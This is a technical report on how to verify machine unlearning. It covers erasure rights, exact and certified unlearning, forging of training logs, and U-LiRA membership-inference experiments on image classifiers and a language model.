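# Verifying machine unlearning: training records, membership-inference tests and formal audits

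## What it means to check that a model has forgotten data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Much of the demand for it comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, subject to five exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that this is one of the data rights people exercise most often. In 2025, 32 supervisory authorities examined how organisations honour it, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Some struggled to delete even ordinary records from back-ups, and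 some offered weak anonymisation instead of deletion. Under *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), people can also exercise their rights over training datasets and, in some cases, AI models.

Suppose a patient asks a hospital to erase an X-ray that it has already used to train a diagnostic model. The hospital can delete the file, but this doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

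The way neural networks learn explains why this matters. In minibatch gradient descent, the training program draws a small random batch of examples, perhaps 32, and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs on them are. It then works out which way each parameter would have to move to lower the average loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats with the next batch, for many passes through the data. With parameters w_t at step t, a batch x_1, …, x_b and step size η, the rule is

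w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w_t; x_i)

The X-ray enters one of these averages on every pass, mixed with the 31 other examples in its batch. The next step starts from parameters that the X-ray has already shifted, so every later update depends on it a little, even when the batch does not contain it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that no efficient function measures how much of the finished model is due to one example. The hospital therefore cannot just subtract the X-ray's effect, unless it saved a copy of the parameters from before it first trained on the X-ray.

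### The retrained model as the standard

The provider is the party that trained the model and claims to have unlearned the data, and the auditor checks that claim. The forget set holds the training examples whose influence the provider has to remove, and the retain set holds all the others. A retrained model is one trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and it is the standard used in the rest of this report. Unlearning does not require the model to fail on forgotten data, because a retrained model may still read the erased X-ray correctly after learning from thousands of similar ones.

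Training starts from random parameters and takes batches in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule and colleagues add that runs on different data can produce the same model. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore shows very little about whether unlearning succeeded, so their definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning succeeds if training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set yields the same distribution as training without the forget set.

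Exact unlearning meets that definition in full. The obvious method is to retrain the model from scratch without the erased data, but doing this for every request is infeasible for a large model. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The provider splits the data into shards and trains a model on each independently, then combines the models' predictions by vote. Within each shard, the provider adds the data slice by slice and saves the parameters before each new slice. To erase an example, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last parameters saved before that example's slice.

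With S shards and R slices, SISA saves the most retraining time when there is a single request to delete an example in the last slice. Retraining is then (R + 1)S/2 times faster, or 510 times faster with 20 shards and 50 slices. Real savings are much smaller because multiple requests usually affect several shards, each of which needs retraining. With the same split, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-classification task, the speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36 times and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained network recovered most of that loss. The provider also has to choose SISA before training begins, because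 it can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Approximate and certified unlearning

Approximate unlearning (Hayes and colleagues call it "inexact") edits the existing model. One common method continues training on the retain set, in the hope that the influence of the other data fades. Another reverses the gradient steps on the forget set to raise the loss there. A third, Amnesiac Machine Learning, records the parameter changes from each batch and later subtracts those from batches containing the forgotten data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the forgotten data still influenced some of the remaining steps.

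Distance between parameters is a bad measure of whether an unlearned model is close enough to a retrained one, because even a tiny difference can reveal the deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Suppose a linear model's weights all start at zero, and each training example affects only one weight, its own. Weight 7 ends up non-zero if example 7 was in the data and otherwise stays at zero. If an unlearning method shrinks weight 7 to 0.0001, the model is extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that example 7 was in the data.

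Guo and colleagues asked instead for a limit on what any test could detect. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained one, both random. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ S) + δ  and  P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ S) + δ

The inequalities must hold for every set S, so they apply to every possible test, including those not yet invented. Any test divides models into those it classifies as "unlearned" and those it classifies as "retrained", and the first group is one such S. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard for private data analysis, which uses them to compare training with and without a single example.

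Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that these inequalities hold. For linear models with a convex loss (one with a single valley, so training has one best answer), Guo and colleagues apply a one-step correction computed from the first and second derivatives of the loss. The correction removes most of the example's influence, and random noise that the provider added to the loss during training hides the rest. Deep networks are harder to certify because their losses have many valleys. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, find only a handful of recent methods with a certificate for such losses.

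Researchers disagree about whether a certificate with ε above zero counts as unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues hold that a forgotten example must contribute nothing to the model, so they reject differential privacy and certified removal as substitutes. Guo and colleagues consider their own notion already very strong, and think that looser ones may satisfy the data's owner in practice. Much depends on the size of ε, which most people can interpret only after converting it into a rate of correct guesses.

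### What ε allows a tester to guess

Take δ = 0. Somebody tosses a fair coin and hands a tester either an unlearned model or a retrained one, and the tester has to name which. Let p be the chance that the test answers "unlearned" when the model is unlearned, and q the chance that it gives the same answer when the model is retrained. The tester's accuracy is A = (p + 1 − q)/2. The first inequality gives p ≤ e^ε · q. The second, applied to the models on which the test answers "retrained", gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p). Adding the two and halving yields

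A ≤ e^ε · (1 − A), and therefore A ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

A right guess can be at most e^ε times as likely as a wrong one. This limits the accuracy of the guess to 52.5% for ε = 0.1, barely better than a coin flip, and to 73.1% for ε = 1. For ε = 5 the limit is 99.3%, so a certificate with that ε would be compatible with almost perfect detection. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding limit for differentially private training with δ included, (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

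The coin can be biased. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) works out the general case for differential privacy, where access to the model can multiply a tester's prior odds by at most e^ε. The same arithmetic applies to unlearning. When ε = 1, a tester who starts 10% sure that the model was once trained on the X-ray can end up at most 23.2% sure.

### Why membership inference became the usual test

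Most approximate methods have no proof, and therefore no ε, so researchers have to measure forgetting empirically. They usually use a membership-inference attack to infer from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The attack works because models tend to be more confident on their training examples than on new ones. In the classic version, the attacker trains shadow models that imitate the target, and so knows exactly which examples they were trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on training examples from their outputs on new ones, and applies it to the target.

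Hayes and colleagues define the membership-inference test for unlearning as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the forget set or one that was never in the training data. The attacker also receives the unlearned model and has to guess which kind of example it was given. If unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set, no attacker can guess correctly more than 50% of the time on average.

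The membership-inference game became popular partly because the alternatives have worse drawbacks. Reordering a network's neurons can change its parameters greatly without changing any output, and nobody knows what parameter distance should count as small. Comparing the full distributions of models is sounder, but it requires many retrained models. A simple membership-inference attack requires only outputs, and its result has a natural zero point, which is performance no better than chance.

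Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues warn that the result of a membership-inference test depends on who is attacking. A successful attack is good evidence that the data still influences the model, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. Hayes and colleagues thought the field was relying on weak attacks, so they built a stronger one, U-LiRA.

### Two questions

In experiments like these, the researchers run the unlearning algorithm themselves, so they learn whether it works when it is run honestly. The patient with the X-ray also needs to know whether the hospital ran it.

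Thudi and colleagues state the two requirements separately. The procedure must have the properties that ensure removal, and the provider must supply auditable evidence of having carried it out correctly. A hospital could fail the first by faithfully running an algorithm that doesn't remove a patient's data, or the second by advertising a certified algorithm while leaving the old model in service. The certificate doesn't help in the second case because its proof covers only the algorithm, not whether the hospital ran it. Thudi and colleagues therefore want certified methods to come with a check that the provider used them.

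The literature often conflates whether an unlearning algorithm works with whether the provider ran it. Bourtoule and colleagues require the provider to convince the user, yet their formal set-up assumes an honest provider, and the evidence they offer is an algorithm that gives the guarantee "if implemented correctly". *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), defines verification as a yes-or-no function of the unlearned model and the forget set. That definition leaves out how the model was produced, although some of the methods surveyed examine this. The confusion matters in practice because an auditor who successfully attacks a model learns that something is wrong, but not whether the algorithm is bad or was never run.

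### What the auditor can see

The questions an auditor can address depend on what they have access to. Many auditors see outputs only, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its answers, as any customer of a commercial service can. They can try membership inference, or test whether the model still reacts to a planted marker, a hidden trigger that data owners added to their own data before training. Most patients will not have thought to add one. The term "outputs only" is a bit misleading for the stronger attacks. In Hayes and colleagues' game, the attacker also knows the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm and the distribution that the data came from, and needs all three to build good shadow models.

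An auditor with access to the model's parameters can compute more, such as how sharply the loss on a forgotten example responds to small changes in them. These measurements only provide evidence about the finished model. To check what the provider did, the auditor needs a training log that records the model's successive parameters and the data used at each step. The auditor recomputes steps from the log, checks that each result matches the next recorded parameters within a small tolerance (different hardware rounds numbers differently), and checks that no batch contains anything from the forget set. Xue and colleagues note that commercial providers often will not release such material. The provider being audited also produces the log, and could forge it by listing different data from what it used. A cryptographic proof that a stated program produced the model is meant to prevent this, but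 it does not show that the program unlearns the data effectively.

Finally, an auditor may have the algorithm itself and be able to run it repeatedly on data of the auditor's choosing. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume this access and also give their auditor the starting parameters and the order of the training data, but keep the random noise hidden. Such an auditor can put a lower bound on the algorithm's true ε, and so refute a certificate that states an ε below that bound. This is the strongest position for answering the first question, but it doesn't help answer the second, because the auditor's tests need not involve the model the hospital is using.

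## What training records can prove: the forging argument and its critics

A hospital that says it has retrained its model without a patient's X-ray could offer a record of the new training run as evidence. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a record of this kind in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. They designed it for ownership disputes, because a thief who copied only the finished parameters cannot document every step of the training. Thudi and colleagues concluded that the same record cannot prove unlearning, because the provider can forge it by naming data other than what it trained on.

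### How an auditor checks the log

A proof-of-learning log lists the parameters w_t at each step t, the minibatch x_t, and the update rule g with its settings, such as the step size. The auditor's recomputation of a step, g(w_t, x_t), passes if

‖w_{t+1} − g(w_t, x_t)‖ ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance for rounding differences. (The literature on forging writes ε for this tolerance, which has nothing to do with the ε of certified unlearning.) The auditor starts each step afresh from the parameters in the log, so rounding errors don't build up over the run. A log that passes at every step shows that the listed data could have produced the model, but not that they did.

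This gap matters little in an ownership dispute. The thief has only the final parameters and would have to invent a plausible chain of steps leading to them, which is about as hard as training the model. A provider that wants to fake unlearning has a much easier task because it already has the genuine log. It can keep all the parameters and change only the minibatches that contained the forgotten example, usually one per pass through the data.

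### Why different data can give the same update

Suppose a model has one parameter w, each training example is a number x, and the loss is ½(w − x)². The gradient is then w − x. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The minibatch {2, 4} has gradients −2 and −4, which average −3, so the step moves w to 0.3. The minibatch {1, 5} has gradients −1 and −5, which also average −3, so it moves w to 0.3 as well.

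Suppose the provider trained on {2, 4} and the person who supplied the 4 asks for it to be erased. The provider writes {1, 5} in the log instead, and the auditor's recomputation matches exactly because both pairs have the same average. If the minibatch had contained only the 4, no other number would have given the same update.

Thudi and colleagues generalise this with a forging map. Let D be the dataset the provider used and D′ another dataset, such as the retain set. A forging map turns each log that training on D could produce into one with the same parameters but minibatches from D′, in which every step still passes within τ. If such a map exists, D′ forges D.

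Some researchers count a model as unlearned if training without the forgotten example could have produced its parameters. When the retain set forges the full dataset, the original model already meets this definition, so the provider can "unlearn" by doing nothing. Exact unlearning has a sounder definition, but a training log can't prove that it took place, because a forged log passes the same check as one from a real retraining run.

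### How far the theorems reach

The update of a real network is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter, so a perfect swap is much harder to find. Thudi and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that approximate swaps become likely as minibatches grow. It assumes that D and D′ both consist of minibatches of b examples, drawn independently from the same distribution. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all parameters. Averaging over b examples divides this variance by b, so the updates from large minibatches cluster around a common mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an update lands at least a distance r from the mean is at most

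q = σ²/(b r²)

The original minibatch therefore gives an update within r of the mean with probability at least 1 − q. If D′ has n minibatches, at least one of them does so with probability at least 1 − q^n. The two updates are then no more than 2r apart, and the swap passes if the auditor's tolerance is 2r. Thudi and colleagues multiply these probabilities over the m steps of a log and over all α logs that D could produce, using the largest σ² that occurs in any of them. D′ then forges D with probability at least

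((1 − q)(1 − q^n))^(mα)

This guarantee is weak unless q is tiny. With q = 0.01, n = 100, m = 1,000 and a single log (α = 1), the guaranteed chance of forging is about 0.00004. This is only a lower bound, so the true chance may be far higher. Raising the guarantee to 90% takes minibatches about 95 times as large. A strict tolerance r requires even larger minibatches, because the formula squares r. Suppose the gradients of single examples have a total variance of 1 and the step size is 0.01, so that σ² is 0.0001. Reducing q to 0.01 at r = 10⁻⁶ would then take minibatches of ten billion examples.

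Theorem 3 avoids these limits by assuming that the provider can choose the minibatch size and draw unlimited new data from a distribution in which any particular example has probability zero. Then, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger finite dataset that can be forged from a completely separate one. The same log could therefore come from training with or without an example, so by Corollary 2, unlearning for minibatch gradient descent is not well defined over training logs, and hence not over models either.

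The corollary concerns definitions, so it needs only one forgeable dataset per tolerance. It doesn't establish whether the hospital's dataset is forgeable. Theorem 3 applies to an enlarged dataset, not the provider's original one, and Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what the forgeable examples look like. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) object that a real provider can't sample indefinitely. They also note that only finitely many digital images exist, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that each has probability zero.

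Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is meaningful only as a property of the algorithm. They compare it to differential privacy, whose inventors found that nobody can tell from a dataset alone whether it protects the people in it, and so defined the guarantee for the algorithm that analyses the data. On this view, a provider can claim only that it ran a particular procedure, and it needs one that outsiders can check.

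They think stricter rules for logs would not be enough. If an auditor forbids changes to a log, the provider can write a new one, and a rule allowing only one training run would be hard to enforce. They see more promise in cryptographic proofs of training, which would establish what data went into each computation. Even then, the provider could actually run the computation on the forged minibatches, so the auditor would also need some control over where the data came from. A later design for such proofs, *zkUnlearner* (2025), defines forging as a game that the provider wins by matching the original gradient with a minibatch of any size from the remaining data.

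### Whether forging works against a careful auditor

Thudi and colleagues also tried forging in practice, using the small image classifier LeNet5 and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. With minibatches of 1,000 images, their forged minibatches reproduced the original update to within about 10⁻⁶ in each of 100 trials. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. This suggests that a provider could deny having trained on most of its dataset at once. However, they forged only a sample of individual training steps and did not measure the error in a genuine log.

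Honest recomputation is inexact because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions slightly changes the sum. Graphics processors (GPUs) run quick speed tests to choose among ways of doing the same calculation, and the choice can change that order from one run to the next. To measure the resulting error, Suliman and colleagues trained four networks on tables, images and text, recomputed each log ten times, and recorded the largest error. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. For LeNet on MNIST it was about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU model and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. The 10⁻⁶ error that Thudi and colleagues had reported as a success is therefore 10 to 100 times too large to be explained by rounding for LeNet on MNIST.

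Suliman and colleagues then ran the existing forging attacks on their own logs. The results depended on how much of a minibatch the forger had to replace and on the number format. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that speeds up training but keeps fewer digits, so honest errors are larger. The table gives the forging error as a multiple of the largest honest error.

| Number format | Every example replaced | One example replaced |
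|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or standard 16-bit | at least 10,000 times | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| bfloat16 | about 100 times | about 1 to 10 times |

An erasure request from one patient usually belongs in the right-hand column, which is the easier case for a forger because the other examples in the minibatch stay the same and dilute the change. But the forger has to succeed on every pass through the data, and Suliman and colleagues found that the error varied greatly over a run. It was small when the model already had a low loss on the example, because the gradients of the example and of a suitable replacement were then both small. Early in training the gradients are large, and the attacks often found no good match. A single step without a good match is enough to expose the forgery. With bfloat16, however, some forged steps were indistinguishable from genuine ones.

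Forging a training step is easiest when the example had little direct effect on it. Thudi and colleagues make the related suggestion that a run that can be forged with other data may reveal less about its own data. But a small direct effect is not enough to treat the example as already forgotten, because small differences can grow during training. Baluta's thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), reports that differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by the order of additions, made training runs diverge within five epochs (full passes through the data).

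The auditor's main difficulty is choosing the tolerance, τ. If an auditor measures honest errors of 10⁻⁸ on its own GPU and sets τ there, an honest provider that trained on a different GPU model could show errors of up to 10⁻⁶ and fail the check. If the auditor raises τ to allow for this, some forgeries will pass. Suliman and colleagues consider the log check adequate against existing attacks when the auditor has measured honest errors carefully. They also warn that recomputing every step may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data. Thudi and colleagues had expected an arms race between better forgeries and better checks, and these measurements do not rule one out.

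### Exact forging

An auditor could avoid the choice by setting τ to zero. For this case, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other minibatch from the training data can produce exactly the same update, and a procedure for testing these conditions on the parameters saved at a given step. According to Baluta's thesis, the test takes about 21 minutes per step for networks with millions of parameters. All 55 saved steps tested, from three image classifiers, were unforgeable at 26-bit precision. Such steps would have counted as forgeable under the earlier method, which accepted small errors.

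Zero tolerance is practical only if the auditor can reproduce the original conditions. Suliman and colleagues got an error of exactly zero after turning off the GPU's speed tests, but only on the same hardware and software. Between two GPU models, the error was about 10⁻⁶, larger than with the tests on. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, work on removing these hardware differences, which would make exact comparison feasible for more auditors.

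The proofs by Baluta and colleagues concern replacements from the existing training data. A provider could also invent new examples, so Suliman and colleagues asked whether any other minibatch could give an identical gradient. For a fully connected network and a minibatch of one, they prove that none can, as long as each example has a single definite label. Larger minibatches are different. If each example has d input values, the first hidden layer has d₁ units and

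d·b > d₁(d + b)

then infinitely many other minibatches give exactly the same gradient. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with 8 hidden units and 32 images the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528. Suliman and colleagues constructed a forgery in this setting with an error of about 10⁻⁷.

However, their method does not guarantee valid images, because it may give pixels values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a forgery made of valid images and conjecture that none exists. They also searched exhaustively through small cases with four-pixel images, three labels and up to 7.6 million possible minibatches, and found no exact forgery. Forging looks easy in the example with {2, 4} and {1, 5} because the provider has to match only one number, but for LeNet it has to match 61,706 at once.

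### How rare forgeries are

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question through geometry. They consider all the data points whose gradient comes within τ of the gradient of the forgotten example, and ask how much of the space of possible data these points fill. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume shrinks in proportion to τ, and for very small τ in proportion to τ^d, where d is the number of values in a data point. For a broader class of smooth losses they prove a bound that shrinks as

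τ^((d − k)/2)

where k counts the directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. With d = 10 and k = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They extend the result to minibatches and show that a randomly drawn data point has almost no chance of being a forgery.

But providers can search for data instead of drawing it at random, and a set with a tiny volume may still contain a usable forgery. Dixit and colleagues reply that a forger would have to use highly atypical data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests on the minibatches in the log. The small volume alone doesn't establish this. Thudi and colleagues prove that if the update changes smoothly with the data, any point close enough to the original can replace it. A barely altered copy of the X-ray would look normal in a statistical test. To catch it, the auditor would have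 to search the log for near-copies of the forget set as well as exact ones, or trace each example to its source.

Dixit and colleagues also show why a provider might be tempted to forge. They prove that retraining with a well-chosen replacement barely changes the final model when the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the step sizes are small enough. The replacement can be very different from the original as long as its gradient is similar.

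### What the replies leave standing

All three replies make forging harder when the auditor holds the full log and can recompute it, but they help much less when the auditor has only the final parameters. Baluta's thesis proves that particular steps are unforgeable, but acknowledges that a different sequence of steps, with different data, might still produce the same model. Thudi and colleagues' basic objection therefore still holds. Final parameters alone do not establish which data produced them, and a definition of unlearning that requires only that some other dataset could have produced the same parameters is too easy to satisfy.

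The objection applies less clearly to certified unlearning, which compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. Under such a definition, one model can consistently be reachable both with and without the forgotten data, since two nearly identical distributions will share most of their models. The definition compares how often each procedure produces them.

Thudi and colleagues point out that a provider with a forging map could choose minibatches from D′ in proportions that give the resulting models the same distribution as those trained on D. In the one-parameter example, the provider would draw {1, 5} as often as the original run would have drawn either {1, 5} or {2, 4}. But this changes the training algorithm, which normally draws minibatches without considering which others they could replace. A certificate compares the unlearned model with the result of a specified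 algorithm on the retain set, so a provider can't satisfy it by changing how minibatches are drawn.

In their introduction, they go further and say that the argument invalidates all existing approximate approaches. Later they are more careful, granting that certified methods give rigorous guarantees about the model but asking for a separate check that the provider ran the certified algorithm, for example by verifying that its training was differentially private. This narrower position is stronger, because the model the hospital deploys is a single draw from a distribution, and an auditor can't tell from one draw which algorithm produced it.

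## What membership-inference experiments show: U-LiRA and the false sense of privacy

Researchers who test an unlearning algorithm can run it thousands of times, so, unlike the hospital's auditor, they can compare distributions of models. Most use membership inference. Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that the usual attacks had made many algorithms look better than they were.

### One rule for all examples or one for each

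A population attack applies one decision rule to all examples, such as guessing "forgotten" whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. A per-example attack fits a separate rule to each example, which helps because examples differ in difficulty. A model may be very confident about a sharp, typical X-ray it has never seen, and unsure about a blurred one it trained on.

Suppose a score measures the model's confidence in the correct label. The usual score varies across unseen examples with a standard deviation of 3, but any one example's score varies by only 0.2 from one training run to the next. Suppose also that imperfect unlearning leaves each forgotten example's score 0.5 higher than a retrained model would give it.

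A population attacker has to detect this shift of 0.5 among scores with a total standard deviation of √(3² + 0.2²), or about 3.01. The best threshold lies halfway between the two groups and gives the right answer with probability

Φ(0.25 / 3.01) ≈ 53%

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An attacker who knows each example's usual score only has to contend with the variation of 0.2, and is right with probability

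Φ(0.25 / 0.2) ≈ 89%

The model leaks the same information in both cases, but a researcher who tried only the population attack would report nearly perfect forgetting.

### How U-LiRA works

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is a per-example attack on ordinary training, and U-LiRA adapts it to unlearning. The tester takes the following steps to check whether a model has forgotten a particular X-ray.

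1. Sample a training set that includes the X-ray, train a shadow model on it, and run the unlearning algorithm to remove the X-ray.
2. Train another shadow model on the same data without the X-ray.
3. Record the score that each of the two models gives the X-ray. If p is the probability a model assigns to the correct label, the score is log(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out probabilities close to 1, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.
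4. Repeat many times, then fit one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores from models that unlearned the X-ray and another to those from models that never saw it.
5. Compute the score s that the model under test gives the X-ray, and compare its likelihood under the two Gaussians.

With means μ₁ and μ₀ and variances σ₁² and σ₀² for the "unlearned" and "never saw" groups, the membership probability is

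N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(s; μ₀, σ₀²)]

Suppose the fitted curves are N(2, 1) for the unlearned group and N(0, 1) for the other group, and the model under test gives a score of 1.5. The two likelihoods are proportional to e^(−0.125) = 0.882 and e^(−1.125) = 0.325, so the membership probability is 0.882/1.207, or 73%. The tester would guess that the model had trained on the X-ray and then unlearned it. After perfect unlearning, the two curves would coincide, and every score would give a membership probability of 50%.

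### Results on image classifiers

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran each unlearning algorithm on every classifier 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per algorithm. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. For each image in the class, they had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

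The experiments compared U-LiRA with the strongest population attack tested, a simple classifier trained on the target model's own outputs. This training gave the classifier an advantage over U-LiRA, which learns only from shadow models. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time.

SCRUB and SPARSITY did best. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its predictions on the retain set the same. SPARSITY continues training on the retain set with a penalty that drives many parameters towards zero. Against both, the population attack scored below 55%, close enough to chance (50%) to suggest that unlearning had nearly succeeded, but U-LiRA's advantage over chance was two to three times larger. If the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%.

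Results for individual images varied widely around these averages. Every algorithm made some forgotten images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. The result for a single image also depends a good deal on chance. Hayes and colleagues took one image whose two groups of shadow scores were well separated and built 100 target models that had trained on it and then unlearned it. The models differed only in the order of their batches. U-LiRA gave an average membership probability above 90%, but wrongly classified ten of the models as never having seen the image. If a hospital deployed one of those ten, the test would reassure the patient even though the unlearning algorithm usually leaves their X-ray exposed.

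### Why too much unlearning exposes an example

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 they wrote for later removal: 100 random strings, 100 items of invented private information such as a named person's salary, and 100 false or adversarial answers. They then tried to remove one group at a time, by raising the model's loss on that group or by continuing to train on the rest. U-LiRA's accuracy on the private information and the false or adversarial answers stayed at 80% or more throughout.

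For the random strings, by contrast, continued training on the other data made the attack much less accurate by the second epoch, but by the tenth it was as successful as before unlearning. A model retrained without a random string cannot predict it, so its loss on the string is high. Unlearning raises the loss from near zero towards that level, and for a short time the two kinds of model have similar losses. If unlearning continues, the loss rises above what a retrained model would produce, and the attack can detect the string again.

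Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the problem of missing targets. The algorithm should stop when the loss on an example reaches the value a retrained model would give, but the provider does not know that value without retraining. Different examples also reach their targets at different times. Hayes and colleagues tried supplying the targets by computing each random string's average log probability under models that had never seen it. They left a string out of further unlearning steps once its log probability reached that average. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Many strings' log probabilities kept changing after the strings had been left out, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss.

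Georgiev and colleagues had more success by predicting what a retrained model would output on each example and training the existing model to match those predictions. On image classifiers, this came close to full retraining with a small fraction of the compute. This suggests that the poor results of 2024 reflect weaknesses in particular algorithms, which later ones can at least partly overcome.

### Harm to people who did not ask for erasure

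Unlearning can also expose the people whose data stays in the training set. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB and SPARSITY each made more than half of the retained images they examined easier to identify as training data. With NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the share was nearly 70%. This is probably because these algorithms train further on the retain set, so the model fits it more closely. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar harm to many retained examples in a language model.

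Retraining from scratch does not avoid the problem. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran a population attack on models before and after full retraining. On CIFAR-10, it correctly identified 80.27% of the retained images as training data before retraining and 90.87% after. These figures cover only retained images, so some of the rise could come from the attack labeling all images as training data more often. But earlier work found a related effect, called the privacy onion, in which removing the most exposed examples from the training data leaves others exposed in their place.

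Fu and colleagues also built an attack that compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning and classifies examples as forgotten, retained or never seen. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, it was right 95.6% of the time even though the provider had used SISA, an exact unlearning method. The old model had been trained on the forgotten examples and the new one had not, so someone who queried both could see the difference. Such attacks are a real privacy risk because they reveal that a person asked for erasure, but their success is not evidence that the new model still holds the data.

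### Limits of U-LiRA

U-LiRA takes a lot of computation because it requires training many shadow models. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) puts the original likelihood ratio attack at 4.8 GPU-hours per CIFAR-10 image, typically with 512 shadow models. Researchers can reduce the computation per image by reusing shadow models across many images, as Hayes and colleagues did. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses U-LiRA as the strongest per-example benchmark, with 128 shadow models. Training even ten large language models from scratch would be impractical. The PaLM 2 experiment was feasible only because each shadow model started from the same pre-trained network and needed just a short fine-tuning run, and it still used only ten shadow models for each side of the comparison.

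U-LiRA also assumes that whoever runs it knows the provider's algorithms and data, which few outsiders do. Hayes and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that privacy is a worst-case property, which is reasonable for research on algorithms. But an auditor would have to get the details from the hospital, and if the hospital misdescribed its procedure, the auditor would build the shadow models using the wrong one.

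U-LiRA's Gaussian fit can hide leakage. For instance, models that never saw an example might give it scores clustered around 0, while models that unlearned it might give scores in two clusters, one on each side of 0. The two groups can have the same mean and variance, so the fitted Gaussians are nearly identical even though the scores are easy to tell apart. In a toy case like this, U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. A kernel density estimate, which follows the actual shape of the data, raised this to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, accuracy was 50.1% with the Gaussian fit and 55.6% with the kernel density estimate.

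Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, also use density estimates in their own attack, RULI. They argue that U-LiRA understates the danger by testing randomly chosen examples, most of which models memorise only weakly. They put highly memorised examples into an otherwise ordinary forget set and attacked only those. After unlearning with one algorithm that raises the loss, RULI identified at least 20% of the highly memorised CIFAR-10 images while wrongly flagging only 1% of unseen ones. For short word sequences in a language model, it identified up to 54% at the same error rate. Random guessing would identify 1%. A person with an unusual X-ray is therefore at much greater risk than average accuracy suggests.

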